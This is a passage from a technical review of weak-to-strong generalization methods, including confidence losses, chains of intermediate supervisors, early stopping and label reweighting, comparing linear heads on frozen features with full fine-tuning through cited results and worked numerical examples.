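| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 25.6 |

On ImageNet, the confidence loss raised accuracy by 1.4 points and the PGR from about 61% to 68%. It also raised accuracy by about a point on the wildlife and tissue images. On the satellite images, where the plain student was already worse than its supervisor, it lowered accuracy by nearly a point. This drop is expected from the argument about disagreements, because the confidence loss reinforces the student's answers even when the supervisor is right in most of the disagreements.

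The rule isn't exact. When the same researchers used supervisors trained on different parts of these three datasets, plain students averaged 46.3%, below the supervisors' 47.4%. The confidence loss still raised the students' average to 46.9%.

Results on text were less favourable. The confidence loss scored below plain training in six of seven comparisons on product reviews and medical questions, though never by more than 0.6 points. Jeon and colleagues describe their general method as using a linear classifier on a frozen network, but they do not repeat this when describing the text experiments, so counting these as head-only results would be risky.

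### From the head to the whole network

The confidence loss became well known through Burns and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs on language tasks. Across 22 datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it made little difference or reduced accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on the largest student does not explain its gain. However, the result dates from 2023 and comes from one private family of models.

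The squared-distance and entropy terms both helped in preliminary experiments with linear heads, but under full fine-tuning they generally did worse than the main confidence loss. This is one of the few documented cases in which results from frozen features could have led a researcher to choose the wrong method. Someone who saw only the gain on a head might have used one of these terms in the full run. But the paper gives no figures for that gain and does not report how the three losses ranked on frozen features. The order may have reversed under full fine-tuning, or the main loss may have already been ahead and extended its lead. Burns and colleagues also note that they had not tuned every method as well as they could.

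Guo and colleagues' results suggest another change of order, but none of their experiments trained only the head. For image classification on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they trained whole convolutional networks from scratch, so those students had no pretrained knowledge for the weak labels to draw out. Many of the runs also mixed the supervisor's predictions with correct labels. In their transfer experiment, the closest match to weak-to-strong training, they fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B with its standard recipe, using a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy as the supervisor.

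With the supervisor's predictions as the only labels, the ViT-B reached 82.32% on ImageNet under plain training, 82.38% with the 2023 confidence loss and 82.51% with the adaptive one. On iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, the figures were 71.57%, 71.73% and 71.99%. The adaptive loss did best under fine-tuning, whereas the fixed 2023 loss did better with the frozen DINO network on all but the satellite images. However, the supervisors, pretraining and data also differed between these experiments, and the ImageNet margins are under 0.2 points. Finding out whether the choice of trained weights changes the order of the losses would require testing both on one network, once with only the head trained and once with fine-tuning.

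### Later tests on language models

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the confidence loss on GPT-2 models of four sizes. The models were trained to pick the more harmless of two chatbot replies, using 4,000 weakly labelled pairs and three runs per setting. Adding the confidence term to ordinary cross-entropy improved results modestly. Adding it to reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's and supervisor's probabilities, did consistently better.

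They set α to only 0.2 because the term was unstable with batches of 16. By the earlier inequality, a student can then keep disagreeing with the weak label only where that label is between 0.375 and 0.625, so this was a mild version of the method. The reverse loss may have helped because it pulls less on students that are already confident. In the running example at α = 0.2, the gradient is about 0.08 with the reverse loss, compared with 0.26 with ordinary cross-entropy.

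They probably fine-tuned the whole model, though this is less certain. Their theory assumes a fixed representation with only the last part trained, but their description of the experiments mentions no frozen layers. They ran one epoch, or 250 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate in the head-only recipe. Those settings are ordinary for full fine-tuning and would barely move a new head.

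Three of the same researchers were also involved in a later test that leaves no such doubt. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained every weight of GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also offer a theoretical reason why confidence might help. In simplified form, their bound is

student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − R + H + ε

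where H is the average entropy of the student's predictions, R is the reverse cross-entropy between the two models and ε is a remainder. Lower entropy improves the guarantee if R and ε stay the same. But a more confident student may also have a lower R, and Xu and colleagues could show that ε vanishes only in an example with squared loss, not for the cross-entropy used in practice. The bound makes the confidence loss plausible without predicting when it will work. Theory for students that learn their own features has even less to offer so far: *From Linear to Nonlinear*, as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is known in short, analyses a small convolutional student of this kind and leaves the confidence loss to future work.

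Xu and colleagues' results depended on the dataset. On the same harmlessness task, the confidence loss did worse than plain cross-entropy for five of six pairs of models, by 0.05 to 0.38 points, and better for the sixth, by 0.63 points. On a second set of chatbot replies, rated for helpfulness, it did better for all six pairs. Four of those gains were under 0.4 points, but the two with the 14-billion-parameter student were 1.3 and 1.7 points. With that student and the same two supervisors, it had done 0.35 and 0.38 points worse than cross-entropy on the harmlessness task.

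A wide gap between the models is therefore not enough to make the loss work. Plain training already reached above 93% accuracy on the harmlessness task, which left few errors to correct, but between 66% and 69% on the helpfulness task. Xu and colleagues also found that the loss needed careful tuning of its warm-up, and it was the best of the five losses they tried in none of the 12 comparisons. Since the result changed with the dataset even when the models and the trained weights stayed the same, a head-only test of a confidence loss needs to use the task planned for the full run.

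## Bootstrapping through intermediate supervisors on frozen features

A confidence loss changes how the student uses the weak labels, whereas bootstrapping keeps ordinary training but first trains a mid-sized model on the weak labels, then trains the student on that model's labels. Burns and colleagues recount that, before weak-to-strong experiments, alignment researchers had proposed aligning a model only slightly more capable than people, using it to align a more capable one, and so on.

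### The chain, step by step

With one intermediate model and stored features for both larger models, the procedure is:

1. Divide the student-training part of the data into two halves, A and B.
2. Label half A with the supervisor.
3. Train a head on the intermediate model's features for half A, using those labels.
4. Label half B with the trained intermediate head.
5. Train a head on the student's features for half B, using the intermediate's labels.

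A longer chain repeats steps 3 and 4 with another model and another fresh part of the data. Only the first supervisor trains on correct labels. If an intermediate model also trains on them, the experiment only measures how much a better supervisor helps.

Fresh data matters because a head can memorise its training labels. A linear head with 4,096 features can typically fit almost any set of yes-or-no labels on nearly 8,000 examples. It then reproduces the weak labels on those examples, including the mistakes. If it relabelled the same examples for the next model, that model would be training on the original weak labels, as in direct training. The risk is small when examples far outnumber features. Some researchers do reuse the data, including Jeon and colleagues, who ran bootstrapping as one of several baselines.

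Splitting the data leaves the final student with only half of it. Training two intermediate heads, one on each half, and using each to label the other half lets the student train on every example. This requires one extra head, which takes little compute to train on frozen features.

### What to hold equal

Direct training should use all the data that the chain uses. If the chain trains the intermediate on 10,000 examples and the student on another 10,000, the direct student should train on all 20,000 with the supervisor's labels. A second direct run on 10,000 examples is also worth doing, to separate the effect of the chain from the effect of a smaller training set.

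Trying many chains can make one look better than direct training by chance. With four possible intermediate models, there are 16 routes from the supervisor to the student, one direct and 15 through at least one intermediate. Testing them all requires training only 31 heads. But if repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point and no chain is really better than direct training, the best of 15 independent results will still be about 0.9 points above average. A researcher should therefore either fix the chain in advance or rerun the selected chain on new splits of the data.

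The number of tuning combinations multiplies in the same way. With five penalty strengths to try at each step, a three-step chain has 125 combinations, while direct training has five. Using the same penalty strength at every step removes the chain's advantage of having more combinations to choose from. PGR should be calculated with the original supervisor's score as the weak score for both methods, because using the intermediate supervisor's score would change the gap being measured.

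### A linear example

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a toy model that is small enough to work by hand. The correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's features contain only a noisy version of it,

q = √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ

where ζ is independent noise with variance 1, and 0.6 is the share of the feature's variance that is signal. The best linear prediction of y from q is √0.6 · q, or about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², which is 0.40.

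The student's features contain y. When its head trains on the supervisor's predictions, it can express the 0.6y but not the ζ, so it learns 0.6y and its error is 0.4² = 0.16. In the full version of the example, both models also have a very large number of pure-noise features. These let the student fit the weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples, but its error on new examples stays at about 0.16. A close fit during training therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned the supervisor's mistakes.

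Xue and colleagues do not consider a chain, so the rest of this example is an extension of theirs. Add an intermediate model whose feature has a signal share of 0.8 and its own independent noise ξ:

r = √0.8 · y + √0.2 · ξ

The intermediate head learns 0.48y + 0.24ξ from the supervisor's predictions. The ζ term drops out because r does not contain it. The error is 0.52² + 0.24², or about 0.33, so the intermediate is more accurate than its supervisor. A student whose features hold only the true signal then learns 0.48y from the intermediate's labels, with an error of 0.52², or about 0.27. This student is less accurate than it was with direct training, which gave an error of 0.16.

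Suppose the student's features also contain ζ, the supervisor's noise. This is plausible because a large model may well represent whatever caused a small model's errors. Under direct training, the student can then copy the supervisor exactly, and its error rises to 0.40. In the chain, the intermediate has already filtered out ζ, so the student still learns 0.48y and its error stays at 0.27.

The table adds the cases where the student can represent the intermediate's noise. It also gives the accuracy on the yes-or-no question of whether y is positive.

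| Student's features hold | Direct error | Chain error | Direct accuracy | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| signal only | 0.16 | 0.27 | 100% | 100% |
| signal and supervisor's noise | 0.40 | 0.27 | 78% | 100% |
| signal and intermediate's noise | 0.16 | 0.33 | 100% | 85% |
| signal and both noises | 0.40 | 0.33 | 78% | 85% |

In the first row, the chain does worse on squared error only because each noisy step shrinks the signal, from y to 0.6y and then to 0.48y. Shrinking does not change the sign, so classification accuracy does not fall. In the third row, the chain adds errors that the student can copy and that direct training would not have introduced, and accuracy falls by 15 points.

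Bootstrapping helps when the intermediate model cannot represent errors that the student could imitate. The intermediate does not have to be much stronger than the supervisor, because the benefit comes from the intermediate having different noise. In the second row, a signal share of 0.62 would be enough to give the chain the lower squared error.

Real models are unlikely to have independent noise, especially if they come from one family and were trained on the same text. If the intermediate's noise were ζ itself, chain accuracy in the second row would be 85% instead of 100%, which is still better than direct training, but by a much smaller margin.

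The example also suggests how a frozen-feature test could mislead. Full fine-tuning might let a student learn a feature for ζ that it lacked when frozen, which would move the student from the first row to the second. Bootstrapping would then be the better method, and a researcher who had dropped it after a head-only test would have made a mistake. But fine-tuning could just as well give the intermediate a feature for ζ too, which would remove the advantage again.

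### Choosing the intermediate model

Choosing the intermediate with the most accurate labels can fail. In the first row of the table, the intermediate's labels have an error of 0.33 and the supervisor's have 0.40, yet the student has a lower error when it learns from the supervisor.

This fits Li and Cai's result, described earlier, that a student's performance can't be predicted from its supervisor's accuracy alone. They study several supervisors side by side and do not discuss chains. But once the intermediate head is trained, its labels are just another set of weak labels, so the result should also apply to the last step of a chain. All their experiments use synthetic data.

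They also prove that unlabelled data is not enough, in general, to make the choice. In one of their constructions, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical in two possible worlds, but a student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Correct labels can distinguish the two worlds, and with two candidate supervisors, only one unknown quantity has to be estimated from those labels.

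In a yes-or-no task, comparing two students can take even fewer correct labels, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If the students trained through two different intermediates disagree on 100 of 1,000 examples, only those 100 need correct labels. If one student is right on 60 of them and the other on the remaining 40, the first is 2 percentage points more accurate on the 1,000 examples, a lead of about two standard errors. These examples should not come from the final test set, because using them to choose a chain would inflate its test score.

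Xue and colleagues offer a score that needs no labels. It measures the overlap between what the weaker model's features cannot express and what the stronger model's can. When they varied the supervisor and kept the strong model fixed, the score correlated strongly with the student's error. This held in two sets of experiments where they trained only heads, one with 150 small transformers supervising a model for molecules and the other with 22 text-embedding models as supervisors. It also held when they fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller language models.

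That doesn't contradict Li and Cai, since a score can track a trend across many supervisors without guaranteeing that any single choice is right. But the supervisors in those experiments were trained on correct labels, while an intermediate supervisor in a chain is trained on weak labels and may inherit mistakes that a score computed only from features can't detect. The score seems better suited to shortlisting intermediate supervisors than to choosing the best one.

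### What happened when researchers trained the models themselves

The best-known success is on chess. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-family models to give the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess, using the supervisor's single most likely move as the label. Direct training recovered over 40% of the gap when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. They then trained through two intermediate model sizes, making three weak-to-strong steps. This recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as students grew with the intermediate models, whereas it had levelled off under direct training.

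In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer. This is a problem for head-only tests, which mostly use yes-or-no language tasks. Testing on the chess puzzles, where the gain was larger, would require a head with an output for each of roughly 2,000 possible moves.

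Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the gap. On chess, PGR fell as the gap widened, so several small steps should recover more than one large step. On the other tasks, it stayed level or rose. This explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete, because intermediate steps would help even if PGR were constant. For example, with a supervisor at 60%, ceilings of 70% for the intermediate and 80% for the student, and a PGR of 50% at every step, direct training gives 70%. In the chain, the intermediate reaches 65%, and the student then recovers half of the remaining 15 points to reach 72.5%.

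If the real gains are smaller than this, the intermediate's labels must be less useful than those of an equally accurate model trained on correct labels. One likely reason is that the intermediate, a pretrained model, copied some of its mistakes from its own supervisor, and the next model can probably copy them too.

Later experiments are also divided. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) fixed Mistral-7B as the final student, tried each available model between it and the supervisor as an intermediate, and found that adding one could improve the result. *Trust Functions* (2026) returned to Lichess data with the Qwen3 family of language models, presumably fine-tuning them instead of training heads, and found that a chain starting from the 0.6-billion-parameter model beat direct training at all three student sizes. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead found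 that direct training beat chains starting from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Experiment | Student's parameters | Direct | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Functions* | 4 billion | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| | 8 billion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| | 14 billion | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* | 3 billion | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| | 7 billion | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 |
| | 14 billion | 77.7 | 76.8 |

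Two of the three gains on Lichess data are a point or less. The gains grew when the researchers also filtered out weak labels they had reason to distrust. With the largest student, the chain then reached 48.2, compared with 44.1 for direct training with the same kind of filter. A chain may therefore work better combined with another method than by itself, and testing one method at a time would miss this.

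The negative result comes from on-policy distillation, a different kind of training in which the student generates its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them, so there is no fixed set of weak labels. In that setting, longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. This is a reason to doubt that small steps help in general, but it does not overturn the chess result.

### A chain that passed on style and mistakes

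In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tested a chain of supervisors on free-form answers. They had small chat models answer 100 questions in the style of a pirate, and the answers often got the facts wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on those answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The goal was for GPT-4o-mini to pick up the style while keeping its own, better knowledge. Both models were fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, so outsiders cannot tell whether the training changed all the weights or only an adapter.

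GPT-4o graded the results from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Depending on the weak model, the chain's content scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.3 on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and from 3.2 to 7.0 on general instructions (AlpacaEval). Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain protected somewhat against lost accuracy but still passed on too many of the weak models' faults.

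In their own method, the strong model saw a few of the weak answers as examples, rewrote the weak answers, and then trained on the rewritten versions. This gave content scores of 7.1 to 7.6 and 8.1 to 8.3, but the chain transferred the style better for three of the four weak models on both sets of questions. In terms of the linear example, the pirate style is the signal and the wrong facts are the noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo could evidently imitate both, so it was a poor filter.

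### Self-training is a different method

Some papers also use "bootstrapping" for training a model on its own labels. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested this in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets, including mathematics, planning and science questions. They fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, used it to relabel the same data, and trained a second version of the same model on the new labels.

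The second version got fewer answers right than the first. Mixing the two sets of labels helped, but did no better than training on the weak labels alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence and to labels that were less varied than the weak model's. They ran only one extra round and added no new model, so the result is not evidence against a chain of different models.

A head-only test of self-training on frozen features would probably not have reproduced the decline seen in the second Qwen model after full fine-tuning. With squared error and no penalty, a linear head trained on another head's predictions from the same features reproduces that head, so the second round changes nothing. An L2 penalty would shrink the predictions a little more each round, much as the chain did in the first row of the table.

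## Early stopping on a head and in a full model

Early stopping changes only how long the student trains, so unlike bootstrapping, it needs no extra model. For a linear head trained with squared loss, a short formula gives what the head has learned at each step, from which we can work out when stopping should help.

### What a head has learned after t steps

Gradient descent moves the head's weights by a step size s times the average over the training examples of

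(label − prediction) × φ(x)

where φ(x) is again the stored feature vector. The features vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Along the principal directions of this variation, the updates do not interfere with each other, so each one can be followed separately. Let λ be a direction's eigenvalue, which is the mean squared value of the features along it. If c is the head's current weight in that direction and c* is the weight that fits the weak labels best, one step gives

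new c = c + sλ(c* − c)

Each step therefore removes a fraction sλ of the remaining distance. A head that starts at zero has, after t steps, covered this share of the distance:

1 − (1 − sλ)^t

With s = 0.5 and t = 20, the head has completely fitted a direction with λ = 1, but only 9.5% of one with λ = 0.01. The table shows how this changes with longer training. Its last column gives the share the head would fit if it were trained to convergence with a ridge penalty (an L2 penalty with squared loss) of strength 0.1.

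| Eigenvalue | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps | Ridge, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 63% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 1.0% |

The first and last columns are similar because ridge with penalty r fits a share λ / (λ + r) of each direction, and a suitable r roughly matches any stopping time. The usual match is r = 1/(st), here 1/10. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, with this match, the expected error in the weights under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge. When both are tuned optimally, the average error under early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that under ridge. The proof assumes random label noise, but a supervisor's mistakes usually follow a pattern.

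Early stopping leaves the fast directions almost untouched, while ridge shrinks them a little. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied a family of fixed-feature classifiers with some random training labels in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. Wherever stopping helped, a well-chosen ridge penalty did slightly better than the best stopping time. A head-only test used to attribute a gain to early stopping should therefore include a plain head with a tuned ridge penalty.

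The formula is only a rough guide for heads, which are usually trained with cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately and can speed up learning along directions that plain gradient descent would learn slowly.

### When stopping helps and when it hurts

Write f for the correct answer's component along one direction, e for the supervisor's error along it, and g for the share the head has fitted. The head's prediction is then g(f + e), and its error in that direction is

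g·e − (1 − g)·f

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the head has copied, which increases with training. The second is the part of the truth that the head has not yet learned, which decreases with training.

Suppose the truth has size 1 and lies entirely in the direction with λ = 1, while the supervisor's error has size 0.6 and lies in the direction with λ = 0.01. The supervisor's squared error is 0.36. After 20 steps the student's is 0.003, because the head has learned the truth but little of the error. After 2,000 steps it is 0.36, the same as the supervisor's.

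Swapping the directions puts the error in the fast direction and the truth in the slow one. After 20 steps the student's squared error is 1.18, more than three times the supervisor's, and longer training reduces it to 0.36. Stopping early therefore increases the student's error, and at no stopping time is the student more accurate than its supervisor.

Early stopping temporarily prevents the head from expressing slow directions, which moves any error in them to the inexpressible part of the earlier split. This helps only if those directions contain more of the supervisor's error than of the truth. Pretraining may well put the main distinctions of a common task into the fast directions. But a subtle property, such as whether a fluent answer is honest, could matter a lot to the task while accounting for little of the variation in the features.

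Random-feature networks show the same effect in a setting where both models are trained. These are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so only the head is trained, on random features instead of pretrained ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrow network as the supervisor and a much wider one as the student. It proves that the student can do far better than its supervisor, but only if training stops early. The student trains on unlimited data and can express everything the supervisor can, so by the end of training it matches the supervisor exactly.

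They also proved a limit on the gain. If the target is scaled to have squared size 1, the student's error cannot fall much below the square of the supervisor's. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's can be about 0.01 at best.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the student's error at every stopping time, using an approximation that closely matched simulations. In one example, the inputs have d dimensions, the target is a pattern of degree two (roughly, it depends on products of pairs of inputs) and the supervisor has d³ units. As d grows, the supervisor's error shrinks like 1/d and the best student's error shrinks like 1/d². Ignoring logarithms, the student learns a degree-two pattern in a time of order d³ and a degree-four pattern in a time of order d⁵. A student that stops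 well before d³ has not learned the target and does worse than its supervisor, while one that continues to d⁵ has also learned the more complex patterns that contain most of the supervisor's errors.

A single stopping time may not suit every part of a task. When Oliveira and Paquette added a very small degree-four component to the target and gave the supervisor d⁵ units, the supervisor's error was of order 1/d³. The best student's error was of order 1/d⁵, larger than the 1/d⁶ that squaring the supervisor's error would give. By the time the student had learned the small component, it had also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the large one. In another case, the supervisor had too few units to represent the degree-four component, and no stopping time improved the student's error by more than a constant factor.

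### Three stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to train for a fixed length. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs on chess and one on reward modelling, without early stopping. They also trained their ImageNet heads for fixed lengths. This rule needs no validation labels, but someone has to choose the length, and if a researcher tries several and keeps the one with the best test accuracy, the stopping point depends on correct labels.

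The second rule stops training when agreement with held-out weak labels is highest. Burns and colleagues used it both for full fine-tuning on language tasks and for their language heads. It detects memorisation, because a head that fits the quirks of individual training labels starts to agree less with the supervisor on new examples. It does not detect when a head is learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which also increases agreement on new examples.

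On a yes-or-no task, for example, the supervisor might be 70% accurate and the ceiling might be 90%. At an early checkpoint, the student is 78% accurate and shares the supervisor's mistake on 15% of examples, so it agrees with the supervisor on 78%. Later, it is 74% accurate, shares the mistake on 22% and agrees on 88%. The second rule picks the later checkpoint, which lowers the PGR from 40% to 20%.

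The third rule stops when accuracy on correct labels is highest, and would pick the earlier checkpoint. But a real application may have no correct labels, so this rule can't be used as a training method. It is still a useful diagnostic because the difference between its result and the second rule's shows how much a better stopping rule could gain. Burns and colleagues call it cheating and note that the best accuracy along a noisy curve slightly overstates the student's true accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of correct labels and scoring it on another removes this bias.

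Comparing all three rules on a head takes very little extra work. A researcher can save the weights at steps 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, then score each copy on the stored features. With squared loss, saving the weights is unnecessary because the formula gives them at any step once the eigenvalues and directions are known.

### Overfitting under full fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues measured how much the stopping point matters when all the weights are trained. On language tasks, using correct labels to choose when to stop gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than using weak labels to choose. Stopping on weak labels therefore raised PGR by only about five points, a third of the gain from stopping on correct labels.

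On reward modelling, using correct labels to choose when to stop added about five points compared with training to the end. That is a lot for this task, since plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The improvement came on top of the gain from another method, which first trained the student on the text of the reward data without preference labels.

The reward-modelling runs lasted a single epoch, so the student saw each comparison only once. When the supervisor and student were far apart in size, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. Since no examples had been repeated, the student was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising examples. When the two models were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout, so stopping early would not have helped.

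The confidence loss reduced this overfitting. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop added about 15 points of PGR under plain training, but only about five with the confidence loss.

The loss seems to have done more than substitute for a better stopping point. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR by more than 50 points, compared with the 15 points that a better stopping point added to plain training. When the margin between methods is smaller, though, the stopping rule could determine which one ranks first, so every method should use the same rule.

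The best stopping point also depends on the kind of error in the labels. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same rate, accuracy often improved throughout training, whereas with real supervisors it often improved and then declined. A stopping point chosen on randomly flipped labels would therefore tend to be too late for a real supervisor.

### Networks that learn their own features

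The small convolutional student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* has to learn its own features. Each input contains noise plus an easy signal, a hard signal, or both. The supervisor is a linear network, which can use the easy signals but can only guess on inputs with a hard signal alone. The student can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

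Whether to stop training the student early depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, largely by memorising the noise in each input. With too few examples it does about as badly as its supervisor, but with somewhat more it generalises well despite the memorised mistakes. Early stopping is not essential in either case.

When data are plentiful, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. The paper proves that early in training the student reaches a point where it answers every training example correctly, even those with wrong weak labels, and is almost perfect on new examples. Further training then reduced its accuracy in the experiments, but this decline has not been proved theoretically.

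The suggested cause is that wrong labels produce much larger gradients than correct ones once the student is confident of the correct answer. At 95% confidence, an example's gradient on the logit is 0.05 if its label is correct and 0.95 if it is wrong, so one wrong label has as much effect as 19 correct ones. If the wrong labels are concentrated on inputs with only a hard signal, their combined effect can make the student unlearn that signal.

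The simulated supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 training examples, the student finished close to that level, and with 2,000 it finished above it. With 20,000, its accuracy was nearly perfect early in training and then fell. A second experiment used altered images of handwritten digits, with different networks and no early stopping. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. This pattern fits the theory, but the support is weak because results varied by one to four points from run to run.

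These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in which large networks gained nothing from early stopping. The training set held 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. As training went on, a head on fixed random features got worse at telling new cats from dogs, and so did smaller or shallower networks trained in full. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted all the random labels. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

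The difference probably comes from the labels. A large network can memorise a random label without changing its answers on other pictures. But a real supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, and a network that learns the pattern will repeat it on new inputs. This would explain why large networks can tolerate random errors and yet need early stopping when they learn from a weaker model. The experiment does show that a decline on a head need not reappear in a full model, at least when the errors are random.

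### Why the number of epochs does not carry over

If a head on frozen features does best after ten epochs, that doesn't justify fine-tuning the full model for ten epochs, or for any fixed fraction of ten.

This is partly because the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a head has learned. The formula depends on the number of steps, the step size and the eigenvalues. Halving every stored feature cuts each eigenvalue to a quarter, so the head needs about 80 steps instead of 20 to reach the same point, even though the task and labels are the same. Standardising the features, or taking them from another layer, also changes the eigenvalues and therefore the best stopping point.

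The training recipes also differ. With 20,000 examples, the 200-epoch recipe for heads makes about 31,000 updates in batches of 128, while two epochs of fine-tuning in batches of 32 make 1,250. Matching the number of updates would still leave a difference, because the two kinds of training start from different weights. In their language experiments with full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues started the classifier with the weights the model used to predict the words "0" and "1". The classifier could therefore draw on what the model had learned in pretraining from the start, whereas a head that starts at zero has to learn the task from the labels.

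The most important difference is that full fine-tuning changes the features. If a supervisor error lies in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001, a head fits 1% of it in 20 steps. If fine-tuning made the features ten times larger in that direction, the eigenvalue would rise to 0.1, and 20 steps starting from zero would fit 64% of the error. Fine-tuning could equally enlarge a direction that holds the true signal, so that the student learns the task sooner and can stop earlier. We cannot tell from the eigenvalues of the frozen features which will happen.

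The shape of the head's training curve is more informative than the position of its peak. If accuracy on correct labels falls while agreement with held-out weak labels rises, the head is learning the supervisor's systematic errors. A fully fine-tuned model is at risk of copying these errors too, because it starts with the same features that let the head copy them. If accuracy and agreement fall together, the head is more likely memorising individual labels, which a regularisation penalty or more data may fix. Even if the head's accuracy never falls, the full model may still copy the supervisor's errors, because fine-tuning could create the features that the head lacked.

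## Reweighting and filtering weak labels

Early stopping limits how closely a student fits the weak labels as a whole. Reweighting sets that limit label by label, so that doubtful labels influence training less than reliable ones. If ỹᵢ is the weak label of example i and wᵢ is its weight, the student minimises

(1/Z) Σ wᵢ · loss(prediction for example i, ỹᵢ), where Z = Σ wᵢ

For a linear head, each example contributes a gradient of wᵢ(p − ỹᵢ)φ(xᵢ), where p is the student's probability and φ(x) is the stored feature vector. A small weight weakens the pull towards a wrong label but, unlike a strong confidence loss, can't reverse it.

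Dividing by Z matters if the head also has an L2 penalty. Without the division, halving every example's weight would double the penalty's relative strength, and any gain could come from the stronger penalty instead of the reweighting. Filtering carries the same risk if the losses are summed instead of averaged. Scikit-learn's logistic regression sums them, so keeping a tenth of the examples makes its penalty ten times stronger relative to the data.

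### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to weight labels is by the supervisor's own confidence. *MAST* (2026), a paper on detecting animal sounds in recordings, proves that this lowers the effective share of wrong labels if errors become rarer as confidence rises. Suppose half of the labels have a confidence of 0.9 and are wrong 10% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are wrong 40% of the time. Unweighted, 25% of the labels are wrong. Using the confidences as weights lowers the effective error rate only to 22%. Rescaling them to run from 0 at chance (0.5) to 1 at certainty gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which lower it to 16%.

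Soft labels already weight examples partly by the supervisor's confidence. A head initialized at zero gives every example a probability of 0.5, so its first gradient is four times as large for a soft label of 0.9 as for one of 0.6. Adding confidence weights to soft labels therefore counts confidence twice. Neither soft labels nor confidence weights help with the supervisor's confident mistakes.

A researcher can instead use the student's features to weight each example by how well its weak label agrees with those of its neighbours. For each example, they find, say, the ten most similar stored feature vectors and set the weight to the share with the same weak label. With 20,000 examples and 4,096 features, comparing every pair takes about as much computation as running a seven-billion-parameter model on two or three short texts. This can catch isolated errors, but if the supervisor mislabels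 a whole cluster of similar examples, the wrong labels match each other and get high weights.

A probe can also flag doubtful labels. The researcher trains a probe on part of the weakly labelled data, applies it to the rest, and gives less weight to labels that differ from its predictions. Rotating the parts and training a new probe each time ensures that no probe is used to check labels it was trained on. If the probes are 75% accurate and their predictions differ from a 70% accurate supervisor's labels on 15% of examples, dropping those examples raises the accuracy of the remaining labels to about 76%. But the probes also make all the errors that remain, so a new probe trained on the same features would probably repeat many of them.

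The fourth source is a separate model that learns from correct labels when to trust the supervisor.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

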